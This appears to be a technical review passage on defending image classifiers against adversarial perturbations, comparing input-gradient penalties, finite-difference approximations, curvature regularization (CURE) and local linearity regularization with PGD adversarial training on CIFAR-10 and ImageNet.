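A ReLU unit has slope 0 when it is off and 1 when it is on, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink. In the equations of the 1998 chapter by Simard and colleagues, the signal at each unit during the second backward pass is the usual signal plus a term proportional to the second derivative of the activation function. This term measures how the unit's slope would change if its input changed. In a ReLU network it is always zero, so training gets no information about units that are about to switch on or off.

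*Shaping & Monitoring Models* derives the gradient of the penalty for a ReLU network that returns a single score. This gradient has the same structure as an ordinary backpropagation update, except that the forward pass carries the direction v instead of the input. The biases, which set each unit's threshold, receive no gradient.

With a classification loss, the biases receive a gradient from the penalty, but only through the output probabilities. According to *Why Adversarial Training of ReLU Networks Is Difficult?* (2022), the second derivative of the loss with respect to the input keeps only the term from the curvature of the output loss, and so does the mixed derivative with respect to an input and a bias. The penalty can therefore change the biases only by changing the model's confidence, which does not necessarily make any decision more robust.

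A loss with two thresholds a and b shows the effect:

L = max(0, x − a) + max(0, x − b)

When x = 1, a = 0.5, b = 1.05 and ε = 0.1, the second unit is off at the clean input, but some perturbations within the attacker's budget switch it on.

| | Value | Derivative in a | Derivative in b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean loss plus penalty | 0.60 | −1 | 0 |
| Loss at the attacked input x = 1.1 | 0.65 | −1 | −1 |

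A gradient step on the attacked loss raises b, but a step on the penalized loss does not. The two gradients differ by 1 in the second coordinate, rather than by a term of order ε², because the expansion requires a loss that is smooth between x and x+δ. With a budget below 0.05, the attack would not reach the kink and the gradients would agree exactly. The penalized loss is also discontinuous in b. If b falls below 1, the slope at the clean input doubles and the penalized loss jumps from 0.6 to 0.7, a change that its computed gradient does not reflect. The robust loss is continuous there.

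Etmann described these discontinuities in 2019 and argued that they are not a big problem in practice. A later experiment by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggests otherwise. They took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and replaced its ReLU units with GELU or SiLU, which are smooth functions similar to ReLU. After three epochs of fine-tuning, they trained copies of each network with the penalty and with PGD-3, using the same recipe and holding BatchNorm's statistics fixed. The table gives accuracy on clean images.

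| Activation function | Gradient penalty | PGD-3 training |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 59.46% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 59.34% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 60.58% |

The ReLU network could not fit the penalized loss at this strength, and its robust accuracy collapsed too. PGD training, which uses only first derivatives, worked about equally well with all three. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the failure to the ReLU network's input gradient, which is not differentiable, so gradient descent on its norm is not guaranteed to work. Smooth networks also collapsed with a non-adaptive optimizer or too high a learning rate early in training, and the researchers recommend Adam with a warm-up rate of about 10⁻⁵.

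The effect of penalizing the weight gradient also depends on the activation function. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024) reports that a stronger penalty improved the test accuracy of GELU networks up to a strength of 0.1, but reduced that of ReLU networks over a similar range. The two performed alike without the penalty.

Etmann's claim and this experiment may both be right. When the penalty is weak, the jumps are small compared with the clean loss and ReLU networks train, as the CIFAR-10 experiments of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show. The 2024 experiment used a penalty strong enough to compete with PGD training on ImageNet.

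### Finlay and Oberman's finite-difference method

Double backpropagation did not scale to large networks in 2019, according to Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*. (Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues have since used it to train Swin-B on ImageNet.) Finlay and Oberman replaced the second backward pass with a second evaluation of the loss, a short distance h away. For a squared ℓ2 penalty, each training step does the following:

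1. Compute the input gradient g of the loss at each example x in the batch.
2. Scale it to length 1, d = g/‖g‖₂, or set d = 0 if g is zero.
3. Detach d, so that later differentiation treats it as a constant.
4. Move the input to z = x + hd, with h = 0.01 in their experiments.
5. Estimate the slope of the loss as s = (L(θ, z, y) − L(θ, x, y))/h.
6. Take a gradient step on the average of L(θ, x, y) + λs².

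Since d points along the gradient, s approximates ‖g‖₂. In the one-weight model at θ = 1, d = −1 and z = 0.99, so s = (1.0201 − 1)/0.01 = 2.01, while the true gradient norm is 2. Scaling d to length 1 keeps z close to x even when the gradient is large.

Danskin's theorem justifies detaching d in step 3, because d maximizes ⟨g, u⟩ over all u of length 1.

The relation to adversarial training is clearest with an unsquared penalty ε‖g‖₂. The same finite difference gives the weight gradient

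∇θL(θ, x, y) + (ε/h)(∇θL(θ, z, y) − ∇θL(θ, x, y))

With h = ε the clean gradients cancel, leaving ∇θL(θ, z, y), the gradient used in one-step adversarial training with an ℓ2 attack. A smaller h means measuring the change in the gradient closer to x and scaling it up by ε/h. For the squared penalty, 2λs replaces ε, so each example's effective budget grows with its slope s. With λ = 0.1 and s = 0.5 that budget is 0.1, and with h = 0.01 the step uses ten times the gradient at z minus nine times the gradient at x.

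For ℓ∞ attacks, Finlay and Oberman set d = sign(g)/√N, where N is the number of inputs. Then s approximates ‖g‖₁/√N, so the penalty is the squared ℓ1 norm divided by N, and λ has to compensate for the division. On CIFAR-10, where N = 3,072, a step of h = 0.01 changes each pixel value by only 0.00018 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than a hundredth of the usual budget of 8/255. Such a small step crosses few of the kinks that one-step adversarial training would, so the method stays closer to the exact penalty and, like that penalty, doesn't account for nearby thresholds.

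The method needs about five passes if the program reuses the forward pass at x: forward and backward at x, forward at z, and a backward pass through each forward pass. Double backpropagation needs no more passes than this, so the saving must come from something else, probably operations that take less compute and memory. Finlay and Oberman measured a speed gain of roughly 10% on networks sized for MNIST and 50% on networks for CIFAR-10. The table gives total training times in hours.

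| Dataset | Ordinary training | Finite-difference penalty | PGD-7 training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one GPU | 2.06 | 5.1 to 5.2 | 10.8 to 12.1 |
| ImageNet, four GPUs | 20.3 | 32.6 to 33.9 | Not run |

The paper describes its ImageNet training as taking 50% longer than ordinary training, but the times in the table work out to between 61% and 67% longer.

Finlay and Oberman also saw an advantage in the approximation error. If the loss curves upward between x and z, the difference L(z) − L(x) is larger than the gradient alone predicts, so minimizing s² also penalizes the curvature, which an exact penalty does not do. The networks they trained had a much more nearly linear loss than undefended ones, but Finlay and Oberman report no results for networks trained with the exact penalty, so the improvement could come from the small gradients alone.

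## How much robustness a gradient penalty gives

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, believed they were the first to test Drucker and Le Cun's gradient penalty as a defence against attacks. Evidence from the next two years suggested that the penalty took little compute but was clearly weaker than PGD training. In a 2024 experiment on ImageNet, the two defences came within five points of each other.

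### Small images and weak attacks

Ross and Doshi-Velez trained small convolutional networks with the squared ℓ2 penalty on three sets of small images: MNIST digits, photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and letters in many typefaces (notMNIST). They compared these networks with an undefended network, one trained on a mixture of clean and FGSM inputs with ε = 0.3, and a distilled one, trained on the softened output probabilities of an earlier network. They attacked every network with perturbations computed from its own gradients and from those of the other networks.

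The penalized networks resisted other networks' perturbations well. FGSM training sometimes did slightly better up to ε = 0.3, and the penalty generally did better at larger ε. But the penalized networks "seem vulnerable", in the paper's words, to perturbations computed from their own gradients. An attacker who knows the weights would use those perturbations, so the paper's conclusion that the penalty protects at least as well as adversarial training holds only for transferred perturbations. The researchers did not try PGD.

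The distilled network is an example of gradient masking, where a model looks robust because its gradients are a poor guide for the attack. On MNIST and notMNIST, its input gradients were so small that the computer rounded them to zero, so FGSM left the images unchanged. Perturbations computed from another network easily fooled the distilled network.

Ross and Doshi-Velez also showed 11 people images from an attack that kept changing a digit until a network misread it as a chosen target. On MNIST, participants read 16.4% of the images made against the penalized network as the target digit, compared with 2.0% for the undefended network. On SVHN, the shares were 46.3% and 40.0%. The attacker therefore had to change the digit itself more often to fool the penalized network. The study was small, and the differences in how often people found a network's mistake unreasonable had p-values of 0.07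 and 0.08.

The penalty matched PGD training in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, but only under a very small attack budget. The ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties gave almost identical results after the researchers rescaled the penalty strengths. Training length mattered more than the choice of norm. From about epoch 40, the test error kept falling while the cross-entropy on test images and the vulnerability both rose, so stopping early worked as a defence.

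### The case against the penalty

Finlay and Oberman tested the penalty at larger budgets and with stronger attacks. They attacked 1,000 images with PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack, the gradient-free Boundary attack and their own LogBarrier attack, and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image. The next table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks. The penalty is the squared ℓ1 norm of the input gradient, estimated by finite differences.

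| Training method | Clean | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.64% | 29.18% | 1.06% |
| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.55% | 75.08% | 29.59% |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 90.98% | 81.53% | 41.31% |
| PGD-7 with ε = 2/255 | 93.83% | 83.20% | 46.10% |
| PGD-7 with ε = 8/255 | 83.67% | 77.14% | 53.98% |

Finlay and Oberman call the penalty competitive and put the advantage of adversarial training at about 5%. That figure fits the comparison at 2/255, where PGD-7 training is more accurate than the stronger penalty in every column. Compared with PGD-7 training at 8/255, the penalty's accuracy is 12.7 points lower at the larger budget, but its clean accuracy is 7.3 points higher. The penalty's clear advantage was its shorter training time.

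A ResNet-50 with ReLU units, trained on ImageNet with a squared ℓ2 gradient penalty and λ = 1, had a top-five accuracy of 89.74% on clean images, 47.21% at perturbation size 2/255 and 4.07% at 8/255. The undefended network had 93.06%, 9.79% and 1.06%. There was no adversarially trained network for comparison because training one would have taken too long.

The same ImageNet network looked much more robust under ℓ2 attacks, with the average ℓ2 norm of the smallest successful perturbation rising from 0.55 to 1.75. But an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 8/255 can make a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 12 on a 224 × 224 colour image, so this gain offers little protection at that budget.

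There was also a general reason for doubt. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke a series of published defences that relied on masked gradients. Finlay and Oberman write that researchers had since grown sceptical of any defence based on small gradients. They derived a condition that shows what else a defence needs. Suppose the correct class leads the best wrong class by a score of m, the lead has an input gradient g, and the linear approximation of the lead is off by at most ω within the budget. No perturbation of size ε can then change the answer if

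ε‖g‖* + ω < m

Training that halves the gradient and also halves the lead gains nothing.

Finlay and Oberman offered this condition as evidence that their networks were not masking gradients, but they could only estimate ω by sampling. For the CIFAR-10 network with λ = 1, the estimate implied an error of at most 55.30% at 8/255. The attacks reached 58.69%, so the condition is not a guarantee when ω is estimated. The gradient-free attacks are better evidence that the networks were not masking gradients.

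In 2024, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues cited seven earlier studies of gradient penalties, whose results they described as inconclusive or weak on large datasets. Ross and Doshi-Velez did not test against a strong attack, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used a very small perturbation budget, and Finlay and Oberman's method fell short at the usual budget.

### Swin-B on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained the vision transformer Swin-B on ImageNet with an ℓ1 penalty on the input gradient, and compared it with PGD-3 training at ε = 4/255. Both networks started from weights from ordinary training and trained for 100 epochs with an existing recipe for adversarial training. For the penalty, they halved the recipe's learning rate and raised its warm-up rate. The next table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at three ℓ∞ budgets.

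| Training method | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| PGD-3 | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The penalized network was trained without attacked images, yet it reached 92% of the robust accuracy of PGD-3 with less computation. The gap is 0.42 points at 1/255, 1.18 at 2/255 and 4.54 at 4/255. One would expect a linear approximation to produce a gap that widens with the budget. The comparison may favor the penalty at the smaller budgets, because the PGD-3 network was trained for 4/255, and a network trained for 1/255 might do better there. Under a 100-step PGD attack with budgets up to 32/255, the penalized network stayed within 10 points of the PGD-3 network.

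A stronger penalty did not close the gap to PGD-3 under attack. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues fine-tuned the penalized network for 30 more epochs at several values of λ, where λ multiplies the penalty and 2 − λ multiplies the clean loss. Robust accuracy was highest at λ = 1.4, where it reached 52.48%, compared with 51.58% at λ = 1.2, but this was still 3.64 points below PGD-3. Clean accuracy fell to 76.20% (76.28% in a caption), about one point below PGD-3, whereas at λ = 1.2 it was 0.58 points above PGD-3. The remaining gap under attack must come from something the penalty at the clean input does not control, probably curvature.

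Part of the penalty's effect may also be wasted on images that the network already misclassifies, where a smaller gradient cannot raise robust accuracy. The penalized network has small input gradients on many of its own mistakes, while the PGD-3 network's input gradients are almost always large on the images it misclassifies.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also applied the penalty at attacked inputs instead of clean ones. One epoch of this training, starting from the PGD-3 network, raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.37 points to 56.49% but lowered clean accuracy by 0.58 points to 76.62%. A gain of that size could come from trading clean accuracy for robustness. Penalizing gradients at inputs with random noise raised the penalized network's robust accuracy from 51.66% to 52.04%.

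On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, a PreActResNet-18 trained with the gradient penalty reached 39.60% accuracy under AutoAttack and 77.74% clean accuracy. The same architecture trained with PGD-3 reached 42.05% and 69.81%. Compared with PGD-3 training, the penalty lowered robust accuracy by 2.45 points and raised clean accuracy by almost eight, which some users would prefer. Both networks are far from the best on this dataset, where a carefully tuned model may have more than 90% clean accuracy and 75% under AutoAttack.

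The penalty matches FGSM training to first order but can be more stable in practice. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained Swin-B with FGSM from random starting points, its robustness to multi-step attacks collapsed partway through training. Even just before the collapse, the FGSM-trained network was 0.8 points less robust to PGD-10 than the penalized network, whose robustness never collapsed.

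### Why earlier penalties failed: the activation function

Swin-B uses GELU, which is smooth, while Finlay and Oberman's networks used ReLU. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also measured robustness in their ResNet-50 test, where only the ReLU network failed to fit the penalized loss. They weighted the penalty and the clean loss equally, which gives the first-order formula for ε = 4/255 up to an overall factor. The next table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at this ε.

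| Activation function | Gradient penalty | PGD-3 training |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 6.82% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 30.00% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 30.58% | 33.40% |

Replacing ReLU with GELU raises the gradient penalty's result by 23 points and PGD-3's by one point. With a smooth activation, the penalty comes within three points of adversarial training even on a convolutional network, so its success on Swin-B does not depend on the transformer architecture.

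The researchers attribute the poor result to the non-differentiable input gradient of ReLU networks, and the evidence fits this explanation because the ReLU network lost most of its clean accuracy too. If the penalty were merely a poor proxy for robustness, the network would probably have had good clean accuracy and a small gradient norm but remained vulnerable to attacks. The explanation also accounts for Finlay and Oberman's ReLU network on ImageNet, which trained without trouble under a weaker penalty but gained little robustness.

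The test does not show how general the explanation is. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues did not report results for weaker penalties or finite differences with the ReLU version, which might work if the penalty were optimized better. Their CIFAR-10 result may also count against the explanation, because the standard PreActResNet-18 uses ReLU and their appendix does not mention replacing it. If they kept ReLU, a strong penalty can work with it on small images, and the failure on ImageNet must have a further cause. Some of the older experiments may also have failed because of the optimizer or the early learning rate, to which even smooth networks were sensitive.

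### Could it be gradient masking?

The suspicion is reasonable, because the penalty shrinks the very gradient that PGD follows, and a network can shrink its loss gradient just by becoming overconfident. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues made the following checks on the penalized Swin-B:

- They used AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free attack. Adding two more attacks raised the success rate by only 0.08 points.
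- They doubled the number of steps in AutoAttack's gradient-based components from 100 to 200, which raised the success rate by 0.02 points.
- They increased the budget and saw accuracy fall smoothly to zero.
- They increased the number of PGD steps and saw loss and accuracy level off.
- They transferred perturbations from the PGD-3 network. The penalized network classified 63.59% of these images correctly, compared with 54% when a 100-step PGD attack used its own gradients.
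- They ran PGD with steps along the raw gradient instead of its sign, keeping the ℓ∞ budget. Accuracy was 65%.

The transfer test is the most informative of the PGD checks. If the network's gradients were useless to an attacker, perturbations from another network should work better than those computed from its own gradients, as they did against the distilled networks of Ross and Doshi-Velez. In this test they worked much worse. The test with raw gradients adds little because it shows only that a poorly matched attack is weak.

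The gap between accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack is another rough measure of gradient masking, because masking usually makes PGD look much weaker than AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack was 7.1 points lower than under PGD for the penalized network and 6.8 points lower for the PGD-3 network. If the penalty makes PGD miss some successful perturbations, adversarial training makes it miss about as many. These attacks can't rule out a stronger one for either network.

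### Aligning gradients with edges

The input gradients of robust networks look like outlines of the image. For the penalized and the PGD-3 Swin-B, the correlation between log gradient size and log edge strength at each pixel was about +0.56, compared with −0.45 for ordinary training. To find out whether this pattern causes robustness, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a network to align the gradient of a class score with the edges in the image, without penalizing the gradient's length. The network reached 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, about 60% of the robustness of PGD-3 training, and 76.80% clean accuracy. The direction of the gradient therefore matters as well as its size. The method was fragile. The network did not train at all when they aligned the loss gradient instead, and aligning its absolute size let the network satisfy the objective with gradients that flipped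 sign from pixel to pixel.

### The comparison in 2026

PGD-3 at 4/255 remains a standard way to train robust ImageNet classifiers. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses four classifiers trained this way. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects the results of the 30 adversarially trained ImageNet models on RobustBench. Their average accuracy under AutoAttack is 46.69%, compared with 51.58% for the penalized Swin-B.

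The best adversarially trained models are well ahead of the model trained with the gradient penalty. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report that Swin-L reaches 59.56% robust accuracy and 78.53% clean accuracy. A figure caption in *VanillaBench* gives 64% as the top of the range, but its description of CIFAR-10 contradicts the text, so the number needs checking. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues did not train Swin-L with the penalty, and it is larger than Swin-B, so their Swin-B comparison is still the fairest measure of the gap.

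Training with the penalty also lowers clean accuracy, as robust training usually does. Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinarily trained one of the same architecture and found an average drop of 8.52 points on ImageNet. For Swin-B the drop is 6.41 points with the penalty and 6.99 with PGD-3.

Other groups do not seem to have replicated the Swin-B result on ImageNet or improved on it with a better penalty. Some recent work on smoother input gradients has a different goal. For example, Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that training with large learning rates reduces input curvature with almost no extra computation, but they measure how stable a model's explanations are under attack, not its accuracy. An independent replication would be especially useful for larger models and budgets above 4/255, where the linear approximation is least reliable.

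## Curvature: the gap between the penalty and the true worst case

The gradient penalty treats the loss as a linear function of the input inside S. Real losses curve, so the penalty's error grows with the square of the budget ε. The Swin-B results on ImageNet roughly fit this pattern. The penalized network's gap to PGD-3 training nearly tripled when the budget rose from 1/255 to 2/255, and nearly quadrupled when it rose from 2/255 to 4/255.

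### A bound on the error

Let g be the input gradient at x, and let H be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input coordinates. For a smooth loss and a small δ,

L(θ, x+δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + ⟨g, δ⟩ + ½δᵀHδ

The penalty keeps the first two terms. To bound the rest, suppose that the input gradient is β-Lipschitz on S: for any δ in S, the gradients at x and x+δ differ by at most β‖δ‖ in the dual norm. Then

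|φ(θ) − L(θ, x, y) − ε‖g‖*| ≤ βε²/2

The proof has four steps:

1. Along the straight line from x to x+δ, the loss changes by the integral of ⟨∇xL(θ, x+tδ, y), δ⟩ over t from 0 to 1.
2. Subtracting ⟨g, δ⟩ leaves the integral of ⟨∇xL(θ, x+tδ, y) − g, δ⟩. By the definition of the dual norm, the integrand is at most βt‖δ‖² in size.
3. Integrating t from 0 to 1 gives ½, so the linear approximation is off by at most βε²/2 at every δ in S.
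4. If two functions never differ by more than some amount, neither do their maxima.

When the loss is convex in δ, it lies on or above its linear approximation, so the penalty can only underestimate the damage.

The constant β depends heavily on the norm. For a linear model with weights w and squared error, β is 2‖w‖₂² for an ℓ2 budget and 2‖w‖₁² for an ℓ∞ budget. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so if all the weights have the same magnitude, β is 3,072 times as large for the ℓ∞ budget as for the ℓ2 budget.

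*Adversarial LassoNet* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the ℓ2 version of this approximation, with its error of order ε², to select input features. It assumes that the input gradient is Lipschitz on the grounds that activation functions such as ReLU and GELU are Lipschitz. This doesn't follow for ReLU, because the input gradient can jump at a kink, and then no finite β satisfies the assumption. Once the budget reaches past a kink, the error grows in proportion to the distance beyond it.

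For some smooth networks, one can compute a β that holds everywhere. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) shows that if every layer is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm, the Lipschitz constant of the network's derivative is at most the sum of the Lipschitz constants of the layers' derivatives. Training can penalize this sum to enlarge the certified radius, the distance within which no perturbation can change the network's prediction.

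### The worst perturbation of a quadratic loss

For an ℓ2 budget, maximizing ⟨g, δ⟩ + ½δᵀHδ over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε is a trust-region problem. The name comes from optimization methods that trust a quadratic model only within a given radius. A perturbation δ in the ball solves it exactly when there is a number τ ≥ 0 such that

- (τI − H)δ = g,
- τ is at least κ₁, the largest eigenvalue of H, and
- τ = 0 unless δ lies on the boundary, ‖δ‖₂ = ε.

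To see that these conditions suffice, write q for the quadratic function and substitute g = (τI − H)δ. For any other δ′ in the ball,

q(δ′) − q(δ) = −½(δ′ − δ)ᵀ(τI − H)(δ′ − δ) + (τ/2)(‖δ′‖² − ‖δ‖²)

The first term is never positive because τ ≥ κ₁. The second is never positive because either τ is zero or δ has the maximum allowed length.

Let κᵢ and vᵢ be the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of H. When τ exceeds κ₁, the component of the solution along vᵢ is ⟨g, vᵢ⟩/(τ − κᵢ). When the budget is small, τ is large, so the denominators are nearly equal and δ points nearly along the gradient. As the budget grows, τ falls towards κ₁ and δ turns towards the direction of greatest upward curvature.

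Suppose the gradient is (3, −4), the Hessian has curvature 100 in the first coordinate and 0 in the second, and ε = 0.1. The penalty predicts a loss increase of 0.5. A step in the gradient direction, δ = (0.06, −0.08), raises the quadratic loss by 0.68. The worst-case perturbation, δ ≈ (0.095, −0.030) with τ ≈ 131.5, raises it by 0.86. The penalty therefore underestimates the increase along the gradient direction, and that direction is not the worst one.

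If the gradient is zero and κ₁ is positive, the solutions are δ = εv₁ and δ = −εv₁, and both raise the loss by κ₁ε²/2.

The ℓ∞ version is much harder. *SOAR* (Ma, Faghri et al., 2020) notes that it is NP-hard. If the loss curves upward in every direction, its maximum over the box lies at a corner, and a box in d dimensions has 2ᵈ corners.

### Where the penalty is accurate and where it fails

In the one-weight model the loss is quadratic in δ with second derivative 2θ², so the second-order expansion is exact and the gap is θ²ε². At θ = 1 and ε = 0.1 the gap is 0.01, which equals the bound βε²/2, so the bound can't be improved.

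At θ = 2, where the input gradient is zero, the penalty misses the entire robust loss of 0.04. A zero input gradient rules out only a first-order increase in the loss.

Ma and colleagues construct a linear regression in which this failure is severe. In the training data, the first of the d input coordinates varies and the rest are always zero. Gradient descent fits the first weight perfectly and leaves the others at their random starting values. The clean loss is then zero, and so is the gradient penalty, because the input gradient has the prediction error as a factor. But an attacker can still change the unused coordinates. If the starting weights have variance σ², the loss under attack is about ε²d²σ²/π, which is about 0.96 for d = 3,072, σ² = 1/d and ε = 8/255.

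Classification losses curve differently. For a linear classifier with logistic loss, an attacker can lower the margin m by up to s = ε‖w‖*, so the robust loss is ln(1 + e^(s−m)). The table compares this loss with the two expansions.

| Margin m | Attacker's shift s | First order | Second order | Exact robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.187 | 0.200 | 0.201 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.485 | 0.957 | 1.313 |
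| 10 | 12 | 0.0006 | 0.004 | 2.127 |

The classifier makes a mistake when the loss exceeds ln 2, about 0.693. In the second row the attack succeeds, but the first-order estimate stays below that threshold, so the penalty would count this example as safe. In the third row the model is very confident, and both its gradient and its Hessian are almost zero at the clean input, so neither expansion predicts that the attack succeeds.

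### How a multi-step attack follows the curvature

PGD reaches a better perturbation than a single gradient step because the gradient changes along the way. *Clarifying the Behavior and the Difficulty of Adversarial Training* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) derives approximate dynamics for this process. An earlier preprint from the same group, *Why Adversarial Training of ReLU Networks Is Difficult?*, gives the calculation for plain gradient ascent, without the sign function or projection.

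On a quadratic loss the gradient at x+δ is g + Hδ. A step of size α therefore multiplies the gradient by I + αH, and after m steps its component along vᵢ has been multiplied by (1 + ακᵢ)ᵐ. In the example with curvatures 100 and 0, each step of α = 0.01 doubles the first component and leaves the second unchanged, so five steps take the gradient from (3, −4) to (96, −4). With many tiny steps of total size b, the factor approaches exp(bκᵢ).

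The group assumes that the attack doesn't switch ReLU units on or off, so all the curvature comes from the output loss. For two classes, the only nonzero eigenvalue is then p(1−p)‖w‖₂², where p is the model's probability for the correct class and w is the gradient of its score. With ‖w‖₂ = 2 and b = 3, an example with p = 0.5 has its gradient amplified about 20 times, and one with p = 0.98 only about 1.3 times. Cheng and colleagues conclude that adversarial training gives exponentially more influence to examples with large gradients. They also find that it strengthens the effect of the Hessian of the loss with respect to the weights, which makes the weights more likely to oscillate.

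In the preprint's tests on MNIST with three networks, gradient and perturbation norms did grow roughly exponentially with the number of steps. This growth has to stop because the logistic loss has slope at most 1 in the margin. For an example that starts at margin 2, the gradient can grow at most 8.4 times, however long the attack runs. Practical attacks also take signed or normalized steps inside a budget, and the group found in its own analysis that normalization reduces the imbalance between examples.

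### CURE: penalizing the curvature

In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues measured how adversarial training changes the input Hessian. They fine-tuned ResNet-18 networks for 10 or 20 epochs on perturbations from DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest successful change, and estimated the Hessian's eigenvalues at 100 test images. On CIFAR-10, only a few of the 3,072 eigenvalues were large, and fine-tuning made those much smaller. At a budget of 4/255, the original network had 38.0% accuracy under FGSM and 0.2% under PGD-20. Fine-tuning raised these to 61.0% and 56.9%, so the one-step attack became nearly as effective as the 20-step one.

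They also proved how curvature limits robustness when the loss is quadratic. Let c be the extra loss the attacker needs to change the answer, and let κ₁ be positive. The length of the smallest successful ℓ2 perturbation is at least

(‖g‖₂/κ₁)(√(1 + 2κ₁c/‖g‖₂²) − 1)

and at most the same expression with |⟨g, v₁⟩| in place of ‖g‖₂. The lower bound holds because a perturbation of length a raises the loss by at most a‖g‖₂ + κ₁a²/2, and the formula gives the a at which this reaches c. The upper bound comes from moving straight along v₁. Both bounds fall as κ₁ rises.

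The bounds coincide when the gradient points along v₁. On CIFAR-10, the average cosine between the gradient and v₁ was 0.43 before fine-tuning and 0.90 after it, compared with about 0.02 for random vectors. The linear classifier with margin 2 and ‖w‖₂ = 1 has perfect alignment, so the formula gives a single distance, 2.34. The true distance to the decision boundary is 2, and the estimate that ignores curvature is c/‖g‖₂ = 4.75.

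Curvature Regularization (CURE) asks whether low curvature alone can produce robustness. Its ideal penalty is the sum of the squared eigenvalues of H, which equals the average of ‖Hz‖² over random Gaussian vectors z. To save computation, CURE uses one direction where the curvature tends to be high. Each training step does the following:

1. Compute the input gradient at x and scale its sign vector to length 1 to get z.
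2. Compute the input gradient again at x + hz.
3. Minimize L(θ, x, y) + λ‖∇xL(θ, x+hz, y) − ∇xL(θ, x, y)‖₂².

The method fine-tunes an ordinary network for 20 epochs, with h rising from 0 to 1.5. At h = 1.5, the step moves each pixel by 0.03 on the 0 to 255 scale given in the paper. On a 0 to 1 scale, it would move each pixel by almost 7/255. This is close to the budget and fits the stated aim of measuring how the gradient varies across the attacker's neighbourhood. The penalty needs two backward passes, compared with about ten for a strong attack, but updating the weights then requires double backpropagation.

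On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a wide residual network trained with CURE had 83.1% clean accuracy and 41.4% accuracy under PGD-20, each about four points below the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. With ResNet-18, CURE trailed adversarial training by 7.4 points under attack. The wide network's accuracy was still 41.1% under longer PGD runs, and it was 44.5% under a gradient-free attack. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that lower curvature is a driving cause of robustness rather than a by-product of adversarial training. They suggested that higher-order effects or poorly tuned settings might explain the remaining gap.

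### Local linearity: penalizing the error itself

The bound βε²/2 allows for the largest curvature anywhere in S. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure the error of the linear approximation directly:

r(ε, x) = max over δ in S of |L(θ, x+δ, y) − L(θ, x, y) − ⟨δ, g⟩|

By the triangle inequality, for every δ in S,

|L(θ, x+δ, y) − L(θ, x, y)| ≤ |⟨δ, g⟩| + r(ε, x)

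so the robust loss is at most L + ε‖g‖* + r. Training can make it small by making all three terms small.

Qin and colleagues first tracked r during ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10. With one or two PGD steps, r was around 10, and the trained networks had 0% accuracy under a strong attack. With four or more steps, r was around 0.1 and accuracy was about 46%. Their local linearity regularizer (LLR) therefore penalizes r explicitly:

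1. Start from a random δ in S and take a few ascent steps on the linearization error, projecting back into S.
2. At the resulting δ, minimize L + λr + μ|⟨δ, g⟩|, where λ and μ set the strengths of the two penalties.

The last term limits the slope only in the direction where the linear approximation is worst. The networks use softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), a smooth version of ReLU.

The next table compares wide softplus networks on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalizes the difference between a model's outputs on clean and attacked inputs. The multi-targeted attack runs once for each wrong class and succeeds if any run succeeds.

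| Training method | Clean | Untargeted attack | Multi-targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 85.11% | 53.96% | 48.79% |
| CURE | 84.31% | 47.28% | 45.43% |
| TRADES | 87.40% | 50.46% | 49.48% |
| LLR | 86.83% | 52.99% | 51.13% |

PGD training has the highest accuracy under the untargeted attack but loses five points under the multi-targeted one, while LLR loses two. On ImageNet at 4/255, a ResNet-152 trained with LLR and two attack steps had 47.0% accuracy on the first 1,000 test images, compared with 39.7% after 30-step PGD training. Training took 7 hours instead of 36 on the same hardware. LLR had no such advantage at 16/255, where both methods were near 6% and LLR's clean accuracy was 12.9 points lower. On CIFAR-10, LLR needed 10 attack steps, so it saved little training time.

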